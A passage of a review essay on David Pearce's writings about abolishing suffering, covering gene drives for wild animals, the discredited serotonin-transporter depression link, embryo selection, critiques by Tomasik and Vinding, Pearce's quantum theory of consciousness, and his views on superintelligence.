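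Pearce chose elephants partly because they are easy to help. They are large, they don't eat other animals, and adults have few predators apart from humans. Vets already know how to do much of what he suggests. His cost estimates are "back-of-an-envelope", and he warns of overruns and corruption.

Pearce hopes to help an entire species permanently for the price of looking after two elephants for a year, but a low-pain gene wouldn't help in the same way as that care. An elephant with the gene would still starve when its teeth wore out. It might suffer less from its injuries, but the gene wouldn't obviously relieve hunger, thirst or fear. Pearce suggests changing other genes to deal with mood, but the evidence for most of those is weaker still.

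### Would the animals survive?

The fullest reply to Pearce's proposal is Brian Tomasik's *Will gene drives reduce wild animal suffering*, published on Reducing Suffering. Tomasik shares Pearce's concern for wild animals but points out that a gene can work differently in different species. People without working Nav1.7 are otherwise healthy, but mice without it die soon after birth, apparently because they fail to feed. One group of researchers kept some alive with hardier strains and hand-feeding. They got 130 adults from about 2,450 newborns, though survival rose to around 20% as their methods improved.

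Those mice had no working Nav1.7, but Pearce wants to reduce pain, so their deaths don't refute his plan. They do show that someone would have to find out how far pain can safely be reduced in each species, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that for $10,000.

Tomasik also argues that if animals could feel less pain without harming their chances of survival, natural selection would probably have made them that way already. Pearce answers that some useful traits need several changes at once and never evolve if the intermediate steps are harmful. His example is that no animal forages on wheels. This is a good answer for a complicated new trait, but it fits this case less well because Pearce presents his low-pain drives as spreading versions of genes that already exist in nature. Natural selection has had plenty of chances to favour those versions, so if they are still rare, they may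 well have a disadvantage.

The loss of fitness would matter most when species compete. If a drive makes one species of mouse slightly worse at avoiding injury, the drive can still spread through that species, but a rival species without it may take over the habitat. Most of the mice there would then feel as much pain as before. Reducing Suffering concludes that people would have to change all the competing species together, and perhaps their predators and prey as well. That would be very difficult, because a drive spreads at a different speed in each species.

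Pearce raises some ecological problems himself. SCN9A also affects the sense of smell, which many animals need to find food and avoid predators. He suggests first releasing low-pain animals that don't carry the drive into a contained area, to see how they fare. He also wants regulators to have a second drive ready to reverse the first. These precautions are sensible, but a reversal drive would restore the gene, not necessarily the animals that had died out in the meantime.

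Another objection is that helping wild animals produces more of them. If people feed starving deer in winter, there will be more deer to starve the next year. Pearce replies that people once used the same argument against famine relief in Africa, and that the answer in both cases is to combine food with family planning. For animals, this would mean contraceptive vaccines or gene drives that reduce fertility. The reply is reasonable, and vets have already used contraceptive vaccines on wild horses and elephants. But fertility control would add a second programme for every species, and Pearce gives no separate cost for it.

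Pearce also warns that one person could build a gene drive that made mosquitoes carry a deadly toxin. A well-meaning amateur might spread the Lone Star tick, whose bite can make people allergic to red meat, but Pearce says this would be a poor way to win public support. Reducing Suffering predicts that governments would stop anyone who released drives without permission, and that the backlash would hurt the cause.

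### Gene drives since the book

By the end of 2025 nobody had released an engineered gene drive in the wild. Drives designed to wipe out malaria mosquitoes had worked well in laboratory cages, but drives have been harder to get working in mammals. In the first successful test in mice, which Hannah Grunwald and colleagues published in 2019, the copying step worked only in females, and not every time.

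Politics has also slowed work on gene drives. In August 2025 the government of Burkina Faso ordered Target Malaria to stop work in the country, days after the project had released modified mosquitoes that didn't carry a gene drive. Two months later, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature came within one vote of calling for a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year. If governments hesitate to use gene drives against it, they are unlikely to approve one soon to reduce suffering in mice.

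### The "depression gene"

In "The Reproductive Revolution", Pearce gives 5-HTTLPR as an example of a gene that parents might choose. This stretch of DNA affects how much serotonin transporter the body makes, and it comes in a short and a long version. He says people with two short versions have an 80% chance of becoming clinically depressed if they go through three or more bad events in five years. For people with the long version, he puts the risk of mental illness at only 30%.

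If that were true, parents could learn a great deal from a cheap test. The idea was reasonable when Pearce wrote the essay in 2009. In "High-Tech Jainism" he cites a 2011 review of earlier studies that supported a link between the gene, stress and depression. But many of the original studies were small, and small studies can easily show large differences by chance.

In 2018, a larger study by Robert Culverhouse and colleagues pooled data on 38,802 people and found no strong evidence that the short version of the serotonin transporter gene makes stress more likely to cause depression. Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression*, tested 18 of the most studied genes in samples of up to 443,264 people. As a group, those genes were no more strongly associated with depression than genes picked at random.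 They included the serotonin transporter gene and COMT, both of which Pearce lists in "Compassionate Biology" as candidates for gene drives in wild animals.

This is the book's clearest scientific error, although the best evidence against it came out after publication. It doesn't undermine Pearce's broader claim, based on twin studies, that mood is partly heritable. But the heritable part comes from thousands of variants, most with tiny effects, which makes it much harder to change. Pearce says there is no single gene for depression, but his example suggests that one gene can make an enormous difference.

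### Choosing and editing embryos

Parents who want a happier child today would have to use a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The largest genetic study of depression so far, published by the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium in 2025, compared more than 680,000 people who have had depression with over four million who haven't. Its score explained at most about 5.8% of the variation in people's underlying risk of depression.

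Suppose a couple has five healthy embryos and picks the one with the best score. Embryos from the same parents vary only about half as much genetically as strangers do, so the score captures about 2.9% of the variation in risk among strangers. The typical spread between the embryos' scores is therefore worth 0.17 standard deviations of risk (the square root of 0.029). On average, the best of five beats the mean by 1.16 times that spread, or 0.2 standard deviations. If the child's risk of depression would otherwise have been 15%, choosing this embryo lowers it to about 11%.

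Some parents might think that gain worth having, especially if they were using IVF anyway. But it assumes that the score works as well between siblings as between strangers, and scores often do worse between siblings. They also predict less well for people without European ancestry. The gain is also far too small to give parents the 8 or 9 out of 10 that they choose in Pearce's polls.

Several American companies already sell polygenic scores for embryos, including some for psychiatric conditions, and no federal law prohibits this. In Britain, clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions on an approved list, and may not use polygenic scores to select embryos.

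Editing could in theory do far more than selection, because it isn't limited to the variants the parents have. Visscher and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable Polygenic Editing*, calculated that changing a handful of well-chosen variants in an embryo could greatly reduce the risk of several common diseases, and thought this might become feasible within about three decades. One of the colleagues was Julian Savulescu, the philosopher Pearce quotes on parents' duty to choose the child with the best prospects. But the calculation assumes that scientists know which variants cause a disease and can change them all without mistakes. They can't yet do either reliably, and a variant that protects against one condition may make another more likely.

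Clinics also could not legally try heritable editing in most countries with the necessary expertise. Britain bans it, and since 2015 the US Congress has used annual spending laws to stop regulators from considering any trial. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, went to prison for three years. In May 2025 three international bodies representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing for any purpose, including preventing serious disease.

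## How have effective altruists and transhumanists responded?

Hardly anyone seems to have reviewed the book. One reader, commenting on the website Product Hunt, praised the lucid writing and complained only that there was no printed edition. That reader had already read most of the essays. Such familiarity probably explains much of the lack of reviews, since people interested in Pearce's ideas had been arguing about them online for years before Vinding collected the essays.

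The ideas have a much larger following. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In 2015 Pearce spoke at one of their main conferences, in Melbourne, and the talk is online as EA Global's *David Pearce Abolitionist Bioethics*. According to his EA Forum profile, he is director of bioethics at Invincible Wellbeing and advises several other groups, including the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk. A smaller group, Suffering Abolition, names his work as its main inspiration.

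Advisory roles show respect more than agreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk mostly studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale. Tomasik, one of its founders, doubts Pearce's plans for gene drives and thinks Pearce's whole project is the wrong priority.

Pearce's clearest influence on transhumanists is the Transhumanist Declaration's commitment to the wellbeing of "all sentience", including "any future artificial intellects". But people can support the wellbeing of all sentience without wanting to abolish suffering. The declaration also leaves open whether an artificial intellect could feel anything, and Pearce disagrees with many other transhumanists about that.

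People outside these movements are often uneasy. An interviewer for the magazine Farsight found Pearce used to scepticism and slightly bemused by it. In a discussion reproduced on HedWeb, he tells a critic that he is only offering an option to anyone who wants it, not urging "coercive happiness". That is a good answer for adults, but not for children and wild animals, who can't choose.

Academic philosophers have written much more about parts of Pearce's view, such as genetic enhancement and wild animal suffering, than about Pearce. His most detailed critics are friends who share his goal.

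### Tomasik's case for working on something else

In *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative*, Tomasik (2016) credits Pearce's manifesto with helping to make suffering his own main concern. But he thinks people who want to reduce suffering should mostly put their effort elsewhere.

His main reason is that he expects machines to replace biological life within a few hundred years. If those machines can suffer and spread through space, their total suffering could far exceed that of all the animals that have ever lived on Earth. Genome editing wouldn't help them because they wouldn't have genomes.

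Pearce doubts that digital computers can be conscious, but Tomasik replies that Pearce should still give the possibility some weight. Suppose you are 95% sure that Pearce is right. Suppose also that, if he is wrong, the future will hold 1,000 times as much digital suffering as biological suffering. The expected amount of digital suffering is then 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 times the biological amount.

What to work on also depends on how much difference you can make. If your work could prevent a millionth of biological suffering but only a hundred-millionth of digital suffering, genetics would still be twice as good a choice on these numbers. Pearce could argue that we know how to change a gene but have little idea how to make a machine civilisation kinder. The argument also gets weaker as the probability shrinks, since many people reasonably distrust tiny chances of enormous outcomes. But Pearce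 calls his theory of consciousness speculative, so he can't easily claim the probability is tiny.

Tomasik's other main argument doesn't depend on machines being able to suffer. He argues that whoever controls the future will decide whether suffering stays abolished, and that people who can still suffer may gradually take over if they compete better than people who can't. As with gene drives, he thinks suffering may be a competitive advantage, since natural selection produced it.

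Pearce's usual reply is that a happy mind can respond to events as well as a miserable one. Yet he also writes that lifelong bliss "was genetically maladaptive and hence selected against". He expects this to change because parents will choose their children's genes, but parental choice would have to outweigh every other kind of competition for as long as there are people.

Tomasik also makes a practical argument about timing. If biological life is still common in a few centuries, he says, civilisation will either have collapsed or be more advanced than ours. A collapsed civilisation couldn't re-engineer the biosphere, and an advanced one could do it much more cheaply than we can. This is a good reason not to start large programmes now, but a weaker reason not to do early research, because the cheaper methods would depend on earlier research and animals will keep suffering in the meantime.

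As for humans, Tomasik thinks the field is already crowded. Rich people will pay to feel better, so drug companies would have found any easy improvements. That seems right about treating depression, but less clearly right about raising the mood of healthy people. Regulators approve drugs to treat illnesses, so a company would struggle to get one approved for making contented people happier.

He thinks instead that help for wild animals is neglected because hardly anyone will pay for it. In 2016 campaigners couldn't even persuade governments to ban factory farming. Pearce accepts much of this. He says our first obligation to other animals is to stop harming them, and that a debate about wild animal suffering "risks seeming surreal" while factory farming continues.

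### Why not just destroy nature?

Tomasik would rather help wild animals by reducing their numbers, especially those of insects and other invertebrates. People already clear land for their own reasons, so he would encourage economic development that reduces animal numbers and discourage spending on conservation. He tentatively guesses that humans have already cut the total suffering on Earth by about 10% this way. He is unsure of the details, including whether clearing rainforest for palm oil reduces insect suffering on balance.

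Pearce cites a blunter version of the same idea from Robert Wiblin, an effective altruist who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin asks why anyone should improve nature when destroying it is easier. The question is awkward for Pearce because someone who thinks only suffering counts has no reason to prefer a forest of happy animals to a car park, which we already know how to build.

One answer is that destroying a habitat also destroys whatever good lives the animals there would have had. Nobody knows whether the good lives outweigh the bad ones in most species. A higher set-point would help an animal either way, so people who disagree about the balance could support it. But only people who give happiness some weight can give this answer, and it has little practical use until someone can raise the set-point of a wild species.

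In a 2025 interview on HedWeb, Pearce says he is always torn about discussing negative utilitarianism, because the conversation soon turns to destroying the world, which may harm the abolitionist project. He would rather return to his comparison with anaesthesia.

He also takes the danger seriously. In "The Biointelligence Explosion", he writes that idealists are more likely to wipe out humanity than misanthropes or unstable dictators are. He thinks a compassionate negative utilitarian with skills in bioweapons or AI might try it. He gives this risk as a reason to change human nature, but it is also a reason to be careful about spreading strict negative utilitarianism.

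### The editor changes his priorities

Vinding has come to agree with Tomasik about priorities. In *Priorities for reducing suffering*, written about four years after the collection, he still says humanity should ideally use biotechnology to abolish suffering, if this is the best way to minimise it. But he doesn't think promoting the project is among the best uses of a dedicated person's time. The Center for Reducing Suffering reprinted the essay in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023).

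Vinding's most important argument is that people who want to reduce suffering should concentrate on the futures that contain most of it, just as a government that wants more revenue should concentrate on the rich, because they have most of the money. A future in which humanity finishes the abolitionist project a century early is almost by definition not one of the worst. He thinks the worst futures would come from bad values and bad politics, so he would work on improving values and politics directly.

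Vinding also thinks values are the main obstacle to Pearce's project. Ending factory farming requires no new science, yet most people buy its products. Pearce has suggested that people can't have a serious debate about ending suffering until they know what is technically possible. Vinding agrees that this matters for some people, himself included. But factory farming is good evidence that most people's reluctance doesn't come from thinking the problem is insoluble.

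He also argues that suffering may make people kinder. Some studies suggest that people who have suffered become more empathetic, so removing the capacity to suffer could leave fewer people who want to help others. He says that if anyone is going to edit genes, compassion looks like a better target. Pearce discusses that idea in the book and finds it difficult. Raising levels of the hormone oxytocin might make people more trusting, but others could then exploit them, and it might also make them more hostile to outsiders.

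Vinding imagines Pearce's supporters replying that the best way to stop smallpox from ever spreading into space was to eradicate it on Earth, and that we should treat suffering the same way. He answers that, unlike smallpox, suffering has a useful function in the body, so it is much harder to remove safely. He adds that governments already wanted to get rid of smallpox, so a few more campaigners would have made little difference.

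Vinding says he and Pearce both accept that avoiding the worst outcomes is plausibly the main priority. If so, Pearce needs to explain why promoting genome reform is one of the best ways to avoid them, which the book doesn't do. Vinding's later post, *Controlling for a thinker's big idea*, lists Pearce among several thinkers who overstate their central idea. Vinding still strongly supports the project in principle, but he says Pearce is overconfident about how high a priority it should be.

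### Could a digital computer suffer?

Vinding shares Pearce's doubts about digital consciousness, so Vinding's argument doesn't depend on machines being able to suffer. Tomasik's main argument does, and Pearce explains in Part IV of the book why he rejects it.

Pearce starts from the binding problem. When you watch a red bus go past, different groups of neurons process its colour, shape and movement, but you see one moving red bus. Pearce thinks ordinary neuroscience can't explain this. If a million people each feel a pinprick at the same moment, no giant mind feels a million pinpricks. He argues that separate neurons, however well they communicate, shouldn't form a single mind either.

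He also believes that experience is what the physical world is made of, and that physics describes its structure from outside. This would explain why consciousness exists, but it makes the binding problem more pressing, since a rock would also be made of tiny experiences but presumably isn't a mind.

Pearce's solution relies on quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a combination of possible states, called a superposition. He says a superposition of many neurons would be a single physical state rather than a collection of parts, so it could be a single experience. A conscious mind would be a rapid series of these states.

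The obvious objection is that superpositions don't last, because contact with the surroundings destroys them. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that in a warm brain this takes between about 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Neurons fire on a timescale of roughly a millisecond, which is ten billion times longer than even the longest of those times. Tegmark concluded that the brain is probably not a quantum computer. Pearce accepts the calculation but concludes that the mind runs like a film at ten trillion frames a second or more.

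Ordinary computers, including those that run neural networks, are designed so that quantum effects don't disturb the calculation. On Pearce's theory, that makes them collections of tiny experiences with no unified mind, so nothing in them could suffer as an animal does.

The binding problem is real, but it doesn't follow that only quantum mechanics could solve it. It also isn't obvious why a superposition, which combines alternative states of the same system, should join the colour represented by one group of neurons to the shape represented by another. And Pearce allows that future quantum computers might be conscious, so even if his theory is right, people could build machines that suffer, and editing genomes wouldn't help those machines.

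To his credit, Pearce proposes an experiment that could prove his theory wrong. Researchers would grow a network of living neurons in a dish, train it to recognise objects, and record which neurons fire together for each object. They would then look for the interference pattern that a superposition of neurons should produce on timescales below a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Pearce predicts that the pattern would involve exactly the neurons that fire together. If the researchers found no interference, or only random noise, the theory would be false.

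Nobody appears to have run this test, and Pearce says in the book that the technology doesn't yet exist. By 2019 physicists had shown quantum interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms. A single neuron has roughly 100 trillion atoms, and experimenters can't cool living neurons to preserve the interference. For now, the theory is too uncertain to justify ignoring the risk of digital suffering.

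### Two kinds of superintelligence

An intelligence explosion happens because each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one, as the philosopher Chalmers explains in *The Singularity*. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom later developed it into a warning about AI.

In Part V, Pearce accepts the feedback loop but expects it to happen in human biohackers, who would edit their own genes, become more intelligent and then make better edits. They would use AI to simulate the results, and chips in their brains would supply any formal knowledge they needed. He expects humans to merge with AI and then change beyond recognition, rather than be replaced by it.

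Pearce also thinks most writers on the subject define intelligence too narrowly. His full-spectrum superintelligence would need the problem-solving ability that IQ tests measure, but also a unified picture of the world, a self, an understanding of other minds, a sense of what matters, and the ability to explore unfamiliar kinds of experience. He says faster computers clearly help with problem-solving, but he doubts they help with the rest.

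Pearce partly disagrees with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. He accepts this for unconscious machines, which he says could turn all the matter they reached into bliss or agony without any idea of the difference. But he thinks a full-spectrum superintelligence would have to be benevolent.

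Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else being touched or hurt feel it themselves. Someone who felt your pain as their own wouldn't hurt you for fun. He thinks a superintelligence would understand everyone's experience in this way, and that a mind that doesn't care about your agony hasn't understood it.

Pearce's argument that a superintelligence could not be cruel depends partly on how he defines full understanding. If it includes being moved by what you understand, then a cruel superintelligence is impossible, but a very capable mind might lack such understanding and still be dangerous. It also isn't clear that understanding pain always moves people to prevent it. Smokers who have watched a parent die of lung cancer may understand the risk very well and still smoke.

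Even a benevolent superintelligence might not be good for humans. Pearce says it is unclear why such a superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" to exist. He also leaves open whether it might follow classical utilitarianism and convert all the matter within reach into uniform bliss, which would end intelligent life.

### How the forecast looks now

As of late 2026, Pearce's forecast looks wrong about which kind of intelligence would advance first. AI running on digital chips has solved famous open problems in mathematics, writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Nobody has become more intelligent by editing their own genes. The feedback loop that Pearce expected among biohackers has begun to appear in AI development.

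Pearce expected computers to be good at mathematics and programming but to struggle with language and people's intentions, because he thought the latter two depended on a unified conscious mind. Chatbots now fluently discuss consciousness and people's feelings and motives. If they aren't conscious, consciousness is much less necessary for intelligent behaviour than he supposed, and if they are, his theory of consciousness is wrong. He did hedge, writing that it was "probably safest to be agnostic" about whether machines would ever match these human abilities.

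Pearce's recent statements give AI a larger role. In the abstract of a 2025 talk on HedWeb, he writes that genome reform and AI together "make the biology of suffering optional". In the accompanying comments, he says that AI from Earth, rather than spacefaring transhumans, will presumably have to rescue any suffering animals on other planets in our part of the universe. In the book, he had said that looking after the universe depended on biological humans surviving to become superintelligent.

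That brings him closer to his critics than he may intend. If AI carries out the rescue, the outcome will depend heavily on what the AI values and who controls it, even if no machine ever feels anything. Tomasik was already recommending work on these questions in 2016.
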